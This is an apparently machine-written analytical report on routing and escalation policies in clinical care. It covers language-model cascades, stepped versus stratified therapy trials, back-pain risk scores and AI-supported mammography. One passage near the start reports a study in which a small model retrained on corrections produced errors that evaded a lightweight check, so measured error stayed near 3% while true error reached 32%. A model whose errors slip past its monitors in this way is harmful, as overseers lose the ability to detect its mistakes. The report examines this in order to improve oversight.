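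The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the main comparison, the error budget allowed wrong accepted answers on up to 45% of all questions. When every stage rejects a question, the cascade sends the most confident rejected answer, and an error there doesn't count against the budget. A clinic could fix this by sending those questions to a nurse and counting only severe errors against the budget, but it would need many more labelled cases. Conformal risk control usually adds one imaginary error to the count, so a two-stage cascade with a total budget of 0.1%, split equally, needs at least 1,999 test messages for each stage, with no severe errors among them.

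A designer could instead tell the model how harmful an error would be and how valuable a person's time is, and let it decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models misjudge their own accuracy in such decisions and that some escalate far more readily than others. A clinic that replaced one model with another could therefore change how many cases reach its nurses, even if it kept the same instructions.

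### A cheap screen before a costly check

A service can look for danger separately from checking whether an answer is right. A screen that uses little compute reads every message for signs of an emergency, and a large model or a nurse checks the ones it flags. This avoids relying on the first model's confidence in its answer.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages describe an emergency. The screen flags 19 of them and 10% of the other messages, so the large model reads 1,017 messages instead of 10,000. If it recognises 95% of the emergencies it reads, the two stages together find about 18, compared with 19 if the large model read everything. Lowering the screen's threshold might catch the twentieth emergency but flag 30% of the other messages. This would add about 2,000 checks to find one more patient, and tuning the router for price would never lead to that threshold. A clinic might well accept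 the extra checks if a model does them, but might not if they fall to a nurse with a full queue.

The screen also determines which mistakes the service can detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) examined cascades in which a lightweight check decides which of a small model's answers go to a stronger model, and the operator retrains the small model on the corrections. After retraining, the small model's remaining errors are more convincing, and the check catches fewer of them. The error rate measured through the check stayed near 3%, while the true rate rose as high as 32%.

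Operators can look for such errors by sending a random sample of unflagged messages to the costly check. A sample of a few hundred is enough to find common errors but can miss rare ones. In the example, the screen leaves 8,983 messages unflagged, and one of them is an emergency. A random sample of 500 would have less than a 6% chance of including it.

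## Starting with light treatment or matching from the outset: the trials

When light treatment fails under stepped care, patients lose time and some drop out, while matched care depends on predicting who needs more intensive treatment. A hypothetical example shows how accurate that prediction has to be. Of 1,000 patients with depression, suppose 500 would recover with either self-help or intensive therapy, 200 would recover only with intensive therapy, and 300 would not recover with either. Under stepped care, all 1,000 start with self-help and 500 recover. If 40% of the other 500 drop out before the next step, 300 start intensive therapy and 120 of them recover, bringing the total to 620.

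Suppose the service instead uses a score to send 300 patients straight to intensive therapy and gives everyone else self-help alone. This service matches stepped care's 620 recoveries if those 300 include 120 of the 200 patients who need intensive therapy. A random 300 would include only 60 of them, for a total of 560 recoveries, so the score has to identify twice as many of these patients as random selection would. If it does, 120 patients recover without first spending two months on a treatment that doesn't work for them. Stepped care is harder to beat when fewer patients give up between steps. If nobody gave up, it would reach 700 recoveries, the most possible, but it would need 500 courses of intensive therapy.

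### Stepped care against matched care and usual care

In *Stepped care vs. matched care for mood and anxiety disorders*, Van Straten, Tiemens and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 702 patients in 12 routine mental health settings to one of three groups. Two groups had stepped care, one starting with brief therapy and the other with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The third had the services' traditional matched care. Across all three groups, 51% of patients had recovered from their disorder after a year, and 66% by the end of follow-up, which lasted 18 to 24 months.

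The odds of recovery were 1.26 to 1.48 times as high in the stepped groups as in the matched groups, but the differences were not statistically significant. If 45% of the matched group had recovered, these odds ratios would mean a recovery rate of 51% to 55% under stepped care.

Van Straten and colleagues conclude that stepped care is at least as effective as matched care. Their result makes a large advantage for matched care unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The trial's response rate was 69%. If the three groups were about equal in size and response, the lower end of the confidence interval around the ratio of 1.26 would be about 0.8, which corresponds to a recovery rate of roughly 40% under stepped care and 45% under matched care.

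The trial is also an imperfect test of starting with light treatment, because one of the stepped groups began with CBT, which England's talking-therapy service counts as intensive treatment. The services matched patients in the matched group however they already did, so the trial can't show how a well-tested score would perform.

Trials have more often compared stepped care with usual care. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) cites two reviews of such trials. One found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so the average patient under stepped care did better than about 63% of patients under usual care. The other found an odds ratio of 1.31 for recovery. These modest benefits don't settle the choice between stepped and matched care, because usual care may involve no organised treatment at all. In 2014, *Developing stepped care treatment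 for depression (STEPS)* noted that no trial had yet tested the assumption that stepped care gets the same results as other systems more efficiently. It described a pilot for a trial comparing stepped care with intensive therapy for everyone.

Seekles, van Straten and colleagues (2011), in *Stepped care treatment for depression and anxiety in primary care*, found that stepped care did no better than usual care, even though usual care was only advice to see a family doctor. They sent screening questionnaires to nearly 35,000 patients of Dutch general practices. After four weeks of watchful waiting, they randomly assigned 120 people who still had depression or anxiety to usual care or to a stepped programme of guided self-help, then five sessions of problem-solving therapy, then medication or specialist care. After six months, about 48% of each group had recovered from their diagnosis.

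The trial fell short of its target of 200 patients, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, but its records show when and why patients left the stepped programme. Of the 44 patients who got the self-help course, 4 recovered, 17 moved on to problem-solving therapy and 23 left the programme. Five of the 17 left during the next step. Some of those who left felt better, while others were disappointed with the care or wanted to see someone in person. Seekles and colleagues had found these patients by post, and people who seek help themselves may stay longer. Still, stepped care can correct a wrong first choice only if the patient stays long enough for someone to notice it.

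A service can also add steps within a single treatment. Jagayat, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, gave 56 people the same 13-week online course. Half could also get text messages, phone calls, video calls or a call with a psychiatrist, depending on their questionnaire scores and homework. Symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the extra support.

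### An algorithm in English therapy services

Delgadillo and colleagues tested matching by algorithm (stratified care) against stepped care in four public therapy services in northern England. They randomised clinicians instead of patients, so that no clinician would have to switch between the two methods. Fifteen clinicians used each method. Between August 2018 and February 2019, they assessed 951 eligible patients in phone calls averaging 40 minutes. Every clinician entered the patient's answers into a computer program, but only the stratified care group saw a recommendation.

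The algorithm uses questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety, everyday functioning and personality traits, together with employment status and race and ethnicity. From these it estimates the patient's chance of full remission after treatment. It classes patients with a better outlook as "standard" cases and those with a poorer one as "complex". The program then applies these rules:

1. If national guidelines reserve the patient's condition for intensive therapy, as with post-traumatic stress disorder, recommend intensive therapy.
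2. If the case is complex, recommend intensive therapy.
3. Otherwise, recommend light treatment, with the option of moving up later.

The clinician and patient discussed the recommendation and made the final choice together. Light treatment meant up to eight half-hour sessions, in which the patient learned coping skills with a practitioner's support. Intensive therapy meant up to 20 one-hour sessions with a more highly trained therapist. Clinicians in the stepped group followed the national guidelines, under which patients with certain conditions or severe impairment also go straight to intensive therapy. The algorithm mainly added the rule for complex cases.

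A patient counted as improved if their score on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by at least 6 points and was below 10 at their last session. The table leaves out 149 patients whose depression scores were too low at the start.

| | Improved under stratified care | Improved under stepped care | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 264 of 505 (52.3%) | 134 of 297 (45.1%) | 1.40 (1.04–1.87) |
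| Standard cases | 201 of 345 (58.3%) | 112 of 232 (48.3%) | 1.50 (1.07–2.09) |
| Complex cases | 63 of 160 (39.4%) | 22 of 65 (33.8%) | 1.28 (0.70–2.35) |

Overall, about one more patient improved for every 14 who had stratified rather than stepped care, at an extra cost of £104.50 per patient. Delgadillo and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that stratified care is good value for a service willing to pay £1,320 for each additional improvement, and a 90% chance at £3,050. Anxiety improved slightly more often under stratified care, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 31% of patients in each group dropped out of treatment. Treatment matched the algorithm's recommendation for 90% of patients in the stratified group and 63% in the stepped group, where clinicians never saw a recommendation.

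Only the standard cases improved significantly more often, although Delgadillo and colleagues had expected the benefit to come from complex cases. But the trial doesn't show that complex cases benefited less, because it included only 225 of them and the confidence interval for their odds ratio easily includes the 1.50 found for standard cases.

### More treatment or better matching

In the stratified group, 56.9% of patients had intensive therapy, compared with 29.1% in the stepped group. The stratified group's better results could therefore mean that the algorithm chose the right patients for intensive therapy, or simply that more patients had it. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that English services that give more of their patients intensive therapy tend to get better results.

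The standard cases offer a partial test, because the rule for complex cases did not change what they were offered. In the stratified group, 332 patients had intensive therapy. Even if these included all 160 complex cases, the other 172 were standard cases, so at least 41% of the 423 standard cases had intensive therapy. In the stepped group, 107 patients had intensive therapy. If all of them were standard cases, they made up 35% of the 303 standard cases, which is the highest possible figure. If complex and standard cases in the stepped group had intensive therapy at the same rate, the figure was about 29%.

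So more standard cases had intensive therapy under stratified care, by at least 5 percentage points and probably about 12. Some had a condition for which the guidelines require it. Others moved up after light treatment, as 46 patients in the stratified group did, or agreed with the clinician not to follow the recommendation. Matching complex cases to intensive therapy can't explain why the standard cases did better.

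Extra therapy probably doesn't explain all of the benefit for standard cases either. If 12 more standard cases in every 100 had intensive therapy and 10 more improved, nearly every extra course would have had to succeed where light treatment would have failed. Across the whole trial, 28 more patients in every 100 had intensive therapy and 7 more improved. That is one for every four extra courses, a more plausible rate. Chance may have exaggerated the benefit for standard cases.

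The timing of the measurements also favoured stratified care. Delgadillo and colleagues recorded the outcome at each patient's last session, which came later on average in the stratified group because its patients had more sessions (a mean of 7.1, against 5.8). Some people get better with time alone. In the trial by Seekles and colleagues, 55 of 469 people who had screened positive for depression or anxiety no longer did after the four weeks of watchful waiting.

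The stratified group was also larger, with 583 patients compared with 368 in the stepped group, although each group had the same number of clinicians with similar time for assessments. Delgadillo and colleagues attribute the difference to faster decisions, since clinicians in the stepped group sometimes had to consult colleagues about where to send a patient. If they are right, the algorithm also helped clinicians assess more patients, a benefit that the improvement rates don't include.

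But clinicians knew which group they were in when they invited patients to take part, so the two groups may have invited different kinds of patients. At the start, patients in the stratified group were more depressed (16.1 points against 14.5), more often unemployed (22.5% against 15.2%) and more often complex cases (27.4% against 17.7%). The main analysis adjusted only for the depression score. Unemployed patients and complex cases usually have worse results, so these imbalances probably made stratified care look less effective than it was. Unrecorded differences could have biased the result in either direction.

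The main result is also only just statistically significant. After a test found no significant differences between the clinicians' results, Delgadillo and colleagues analysed the patients as independent. By a rough calculation, a correlation of just 0.02 between patients of the same clinician would widen the confidence interval enough to include no benefit. The true correlation may well be lower, because the clinicians who assessed patients did not then treat them.

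The trial is fairly good evidence that the whole policy helped, but weak evidence that the algorithm picked the right patients for intensive therapy. Testing the algorithm's choices separately would require a comparison in which both groups get the same number of intensive courses.

A larger trial of the same tool, StratCare-2, should settle the question of timing. According to the Health Research Authority's *StratCare Trial 2*, the researchers planned to include 1,252 patients and contact all of them after 6, 12 and 18 months, however long their treatment lasts. The University of Sheffield's *StratCare-2* page gives no results yet, and BiotechHunter's *StratCare Trial 2* lists a planned start in July 2025, so even the first patients would not reach 18 months until January 2027. The comparison group again receives usual stepped care, so if the tool again sends more patients to intensive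 therapy, StratCare-2 will show whether the policy has lasting benefits, but not whether better matching causes them.

ISRCTN's *TherapyMatch-D* (2023), a trial registry entry, describes a smaller pilot in which all patients are due to have intensive therapy, so any benefit would have to come from the choice of therapy. An algorithm recommends either CBT or counselling for patients likely to do better with one than the other. An earlier study of past records had suggested that about 30% of patients fit this description, and that they were twice as likely to recover if they had the therapy that suited them. The pilot aims for 216 patients in each group, so only about 64 in each would count towards the main result, which is too few for a firm answer. The study runs until February 2028.

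### One back-pain score in several health systems

The evidence on back pain is more extensive, because researchers have tested the same routing rule in several health systems. The rule uses the STarT Back tool, a nine-question survey that Cherkin, Balderson and colleagues (2016) describe in *Evaluation of a risk-stratification strategy to improve primary care*. Five questions cover psychological factors such as fear, worry and low mood. A patient with at least four of these factors is at high risk of lasting, disabling pain. A patient with no more than three risk factors of any kind is at low risk, and everyone else is at medium risk.

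*Comparison of stratified primary care management for low back pain* (Hill, Whitehurst and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of the first trial, also called STarT Back. The trial randomly assigned 851 patients from ten English general practices to treatment matched to their risk score or to good current care without the score. In the matched group, low-risk patients got advice, reassurance and painkillers, and medium-risk patients got physiotherapy. High-risk patients saw physiotherapists who had trained for six days in dealing with the fears and beliefs that can slow recovery.

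*Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* (2026) summarises the findings. On a 24-point disability questionnaire, the stratified group improved by 1.81 points more than the comparison group after four months and by 1.06 points more after a year. Among low-risk patients, only 7% of the stratified group went on to further physiotherapy, against 49% of the comparison group, and the stratified group did no worse. Global Family Doctor's *Stratified primary care management for low back pain beneficial* gives the cost per patient as £240.01 with stratified care and £274.40 without it. The health gain was 0.039 quality-adjusted life years, or about two weeks in full health.

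A bigger treatment budget might explain the depression trial's results, but it can't explain these, since stratified care cost less. A better treatment could explain these results, because the high-risk patients saw specially trained physiotherapists and the comparison group did not. The trial therefore tested a new score and a new treatment together.

In *Exploring What Factors Mediate Treatment Effect* (Mansell, Hill and colleagues, 2016), reductions in distress and pain accounted for most of the new treatment's effect on disability after four months among 138 high-risk patients with complete records. When the researchers added patients with incomplete records, for a total of 236, the overall effect almost disappeared. This explanation of how the treatment worked therefore depends heavily on which patients returned their questionnaires.

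Later trials tried the approach elsewhere, or for other kinds of pain.

| Trial | Setting | How far the policy was in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STarT Back | 10 English practices | 72% referral to the recommended treatments | Less disability at 4 and 12 months |
| MATCH | 6 clinics in Washington State | Half of patients scored, no rise in recommended referrals | No difference in disability at 6 months |
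| TARGET | Clinics in five US health systems | 42% of high-risk patients referred at the Pittsburgh clinics | No benefit |
| STarT MSK | 24 English practices | 30% of possible patients scored | No significant difference in pain over 6 months |
| US military trial | 2 hospitals in Texas | Automatic referral | No difference in disability at 12 months |

*Effect of Risk-Stratified Care on Disability Among Adults With Low Back Pain* (Rhon, Greenlee and colleagues, 2023) reports the military trial and cites a Danish one that also found no benefit. Rhon and colleagues count five large trials of the back-pain tool, of which only the first had a positive result. A sixth trial, STarT MSK, used a related tool for back, neck, shoulder, knee and multi-site pain. The 2026 consensus makes a weak recommendation that doctors may use risk-stratified care for selected patients.

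### Why the first result did not repeat

Clinicians often didn't follow the policy. In MATCH, doctors had six hours of training, physiotherapists had five days, and the electronic record displayed the recommended treatments as soon as someone entered the patient's answers. *Implementing stratified care for acute low back pain in primary care* (Middleton, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinics still scored only half of their patients with back pain. Doctors did not refer the scored patients to the recommended treatments any more often than before, so the policy could not be expected to change patients' results.

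The TARGET trial compared usual care with usual care plus referral to psychologically informed physiotherapy, for patients with recent back pain and a high score. It did more to get staff to use the score. Clinics got automatic alerts and regular feedback, and staff could earn small bonuses. Middleton and colleagues studied the 33 clinics in and around Pittsburgh, which scored 9,030 of 23,913 patients with back pain, or 37.8%. Staff scored 91.9% of patients when the front desk was the first to note the back pain, 29.3% when the staff who took patients to the treatment room were, and 11.3% when the clinician was. A service that wants staff to use a score should probably collect it before the patient reaches the clinician.

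These gaps in scoring limited how many patients the policy could reach, but they don't explain why TARGET found no benefit, because the trial enrolled only patients whom staff had already scored as high-risk, in both groups of clinics. Low referral rates are more relevant to that result. The intervention clinics referred just 42.1% of their high-risk patients to the special physiotherapy, with rates at individual clinics ranging from 8.3% to 70.8%. If the treatment helped only the patients whose doctor referred them, the average benefit across all high-risk patients would be less than half the benefit to those referred.

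The same distinction matters for STarT MSK. *Risk-based stratified primary care for common musculoskeletal pain presentations (STarT MSK)* (Hill, Garvin and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors completed the tool for 1,056 of 3,548 possible patients, just under 30%. Doctors said they had no time, and the prompt often appeared after the patient had left. Hill and colleagues offer this low uptake as one reason for the disappointing result.

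This reason is weaker than it seems. Those 1,056 appear to be the patients whom the stratified practices enrolled and then invited to answer questionnaires, so doctors had probably scored all 534 who took part. Doctors reported choosing a recommended treatment for 77% of the patients they scored. Even so, average pain over six months was 4.4 out of 10 in the stratified group and 4.6 in the usual-care group. After adjustment, the stratified group's pain was 0.16 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.65 points better to 0.34 points worse. Hill and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.5 points, and this interval does not rule out a benefit of that size.

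In the military trial, Rhon and colleagues randomised 290 patients and removed the problem of referral by automatically sending those in the stratified group to physiotherapists trained for the study. A year later, average disability scores were 5.14 with stratified care and 5.16 with usual care. This is the best evidence that following the policy more closely isn't enough. But only 21 patients (7%) were high-risk, compared with 28% in the original trial, and the average age was 34 instead of 50. A younger group with so few high-risk patients could gain little from special treatment for them, however well it worked.

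The treatments on offer also differed. The Washington clinics could not offer the intensive rehabilitation programmes that US guidelines recommend for persistent back pain, and Cherkin and colleagues describe access to CBT from a psychologist as very limited. Other options were added, including yoga, massage and acupuncture. In STarT MSK, the recommended treatments for medium-risk patients included weak opioids, which the pilot had reserved for high-risk patients. Doctors in the stratified practices then prescribed more short courses of strong opioids, an unintended effect. Hill and colleagues think this change is the likely cause, and also suggest that the matched treatments may not have been effective enough.

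A difference in usual care is a less convincing explanation for the different results. The share of comparison patients who had physiotherapy anyway was similar in both trials, at 61% in the military trial and 58% in the original, so it would have left the policy about equally less room to help in each.

Finally, the score may measure the wrong thing. The back-pain tool and the depression algorithm both predict how badly a patient will do, but the choice of treatment should depend on how much more the patient would gain from intensive care. Suppose one patient's chance of recovery is 30% with self-help and 33% with intensive therapy, and another's is 50% with self-help and 65% with intensive therapy. A score based on outlook would send the first patient to the therapist, though the second would gain five times as much. The same problem arises when a router sends a nurse the messages with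 the lowest model confidence without checking whether she would do better on them than the model.

Delgadillo and colleagues similarly suggest that some of their complex cases may have had chronic conditions that did not respond to any treatment the services offered. Mansell and colleagues point out that a factor that predicts a poor outcome isn't necessarily a good target for treatment.

To find out whether a score identifies the patients who gain most, researchers must score everyone in both groups and compare results at each level of risk. *Target-D*, an Australian depression trial modelled on STarT Back, allows this comparison because all patients complete the prediction tool and the researchers randomise them separately within each group of predicted severity. The back-pain trials are mostly too small for such comparisons. In STarT Back, medium-risk patients had improved more than their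 comparison group after a year, and high-risk patients had after four months. In STarT MSK, the benefit looked larger for high-risk patients, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The clearest result for any risk group came from STarT Back, where low-risk patients did as well with far less physiotherapy. For a service with a long queue, this could be the main benefit of using a risk score, because each appointment a low-risk patient doesn't need can go to someone else. But a score frees appointments only if doctors act on it, and in STarT MSK, doctors using the tool still referred many low-risk patients to physiotherapy.

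## Screening and triage trials in which software chose the reader

In breast-screening programmes, software can assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists before anyone opens it, so the programmes don't have to rely on doctors to act on a risk score. They can also count their missed cases better than most services can, if they wait two years.

### Two readers and the cancers they miss

Having two radiologists read every mammogram roughly doubles the work. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark, the first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers. Two readers, with arbitration when they disagreed, found 73.9%, with about the same specificity. So about one in seven of the cancers the programme detected depended on the second reading.

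Researchers can't count the remaining missed cancers at screening, because a woman with a normal result has no further tests. These cancers appear later as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. Some interval cancers only begin to grow after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them. But in a randomised trial such tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in interval cancers too large to be chance must come from the reading.

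The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable guide to safety, because a programme can raise it by finding more tumours that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

### MASAI

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme. The trial assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, and the analysis includes all but 19.

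In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. That gives an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a drop of 45%, close to the 44% the trial recorded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the software also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists.

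The researchers published three analyses. The figures for the first two come from *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

| Analysis | Measure | AI-supported | Two readers for everyone | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, 80,033 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| | False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% | |
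| Detection, 105,915 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Final, after two years | Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The final analysis tested *non-inferiority*. In such a test, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new policy could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the policy narrowly passed.

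The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group, or 12% fewer per 1,000 women. A difference this size could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's headline is "Fewer missed cancer cases". The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Choosing a margin means judging how bad a missed cancer is. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. Routing that many women this way saves about 2,500 readings, so a programme that adopts the margin is willing to accept up to one extra interval cancer for about every 2,500 readings saved.

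The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. In the AI-supported group, screening found about 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%.

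Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained from earlier treatment, and others might never have caused trouble. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favour the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Fewer cancers in the AI-supported group at the next round would support this explanation. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

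### How much of the gain came from routing

In the MASAI trial, software both chose the number of readers and marked findings for them. The trial compared screening that used both functions with screening that used neither. Routing alone only reduces the number of readings for women who would otherwise have had two, so it is unlikely to have led to more cancers being detected.

A rough estimate suggests that routing might reduce cancer detection only slightly. *Performance across different versions* applied the software version used in MASAI to Norwegian mammograms and found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had the top score. Under MASAI's rule, the other 13% would have had one reader. If the second reader is responsible for detecting one in seven of these, as in Denmark, single reading would lose about 2% of detected cancers, or 5 of the roughly 260 in MASAI's control group.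 The loss would be larger if second readers mainly catch subtle cancers that also get low scores.

Detection rose by about 75 cancers, so the software's help to readers probably made up for this loss many times over. Part of that help is hard to separate from routing, because a radiologist may look more carefully at an examination known to have the top score. A third group of women, whose examinations all had two readers and the software's marks, would have shown what routing itself gained or lost.

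Trials of other arrangements support the same conclusion. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, software replaced one of the two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists could not see the software's results when they read the images. Detection was only 4% higher than with two radiologists, and recalls were 4% lower. In AI-STREAM, where the software helped a single reader, detection rose by 13.8%, according to Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That baseline was easier to beat because it was one reader without help.

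Ciurescu and colleagues pooled MASAI with these two studies and found an average increase of 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The policies differ so much that their average is of little use to a programme choosing one.

In the Norwegian results, only 45% of interval cancers had the top score, so more than half would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to no more of the interval cancers than the older version had. The router had improved only on cancers that radiologists already find. Cascades of language models have the same weakness when both models struggle with the same questions.

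### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a different arrangement in Germany, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram. The study, called PRAIM, covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The team included staff from Vara, which makes the software.

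The software tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a *safety net*. The radiologist first read the images without further help, and if she judged them unsuspicious, an alert showed her the region the software had flagged and prompted her to reconsider.

After adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

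PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the viewer that displayed the software's results. Some read the "normal" examinations in it and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because that viewer had better tools for suspicious cases. This left the software group with fewer cancers to find. The unadjusted cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, a difference of 8%. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the tag and for who read the images, and they used simulations to choose a method that removed the bias. The correction is reasonable, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it.

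PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. About 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000 and could have been due to chance. There is therefore more reason to suspect overdiagnosis in PRAIM than in MASAI, and the 2025 paper has no data on interval cancers that might counter that suspicion.

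PRAIM shows more clearly than MASAI where the gain came from, because the software recorded each alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. The safety net is a form of routing in which the person decides first and the software then flags cases for a second look.

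The "normal" tag, by contrast, may have made some readers less careful. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the software group, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations. In the comparison group, they found 25 in 107,164 examinations that the software had also classed as normal. At the comparison group's rate, the software group would have found 36. The difference is close to what chance could produce, and the groups were not randomised.

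Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a policy in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. Radiologists would read 57% fewer examinations, and compared with standard reading, recalls would be 15% lower and detection 16.7% higher. In the software group, this policy would have missed the 20 cancers, one for about every 7,700 women whose images would have gone unread, and spared 1,905 women a recall. If the true number of detectable cancers was 36, it would have missed one for every 4,300. Neither figure includes cancers that the radiologists also missed, so judging whether the policy is safe would require data on interval cancers.

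### Emergency departments

Most research on AI in emergency triage has not tested a policy on patients. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 comparative studies of AI, remote assessment and other digital tools at patients' first contact with emergency or acute care. They combined the results of four studies in which models predicted which adults would deteriorate or need critical care. The average AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.874. In four studies that compared a model directly with conventional triage, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

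These results measure only ranking. A department also has to choose a cut-off, and a model that ranks patients better than a nurse does will still miss more patients than the nurse if the cut-off is too high. The review found that studies often reported too little about calibration or performance at particular cut-offs, and that few had tested their models on patients from elsewhere.

Ashour and El-Banna then modelled 10,000 emergency visits. Under their assumptions about cut-offs and how common critical illness is, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms, or between one and ten extra false alarms for each miss avoided. Many departments would accept this, since surgeons' guidelines for trauma allow 25–35% overtriage. But no one has observed these numbers in a hospital, and a department with a different cut-off or mix of patients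 could get quite different ones.

The review includes some results from services in use. Remote assessment by phone or video cut the time to a clinical assessment by 15–40% in some reports, and the share of patients who left without seeing anyone fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. These gains are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether software can pick the right patients to go first.

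### A model that checks the clinician's notes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. As with PRAIM's safety net, a person assessed each case before the software did. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult, typed their notes as usual. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Red meant a critical concern. The clinician could follow or ignore the advice.

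WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one case in which a clinical officer listened to an infant's chest and heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The officer, who credits the tool with helping her, said that on any other day the child would have gone home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later trial was a stricter test because it randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Its main outcome was treatment failure, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis.

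Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients.

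The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other group, while a second clinic had 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. A benefit that appears only after adjustment and is not statistically significant is still weak evidence that patients gained.

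The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients. A co-author quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives another reason for the small effect, which is that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so better decisions may change few outcomes.

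The clinicians' responses to the alerts also limited what the tool could do. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

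The panel also rated the notes for 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This result may overstate the change in care, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the notes. Measures of what they did, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure, showed no clear improvement.

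### When a second look helps

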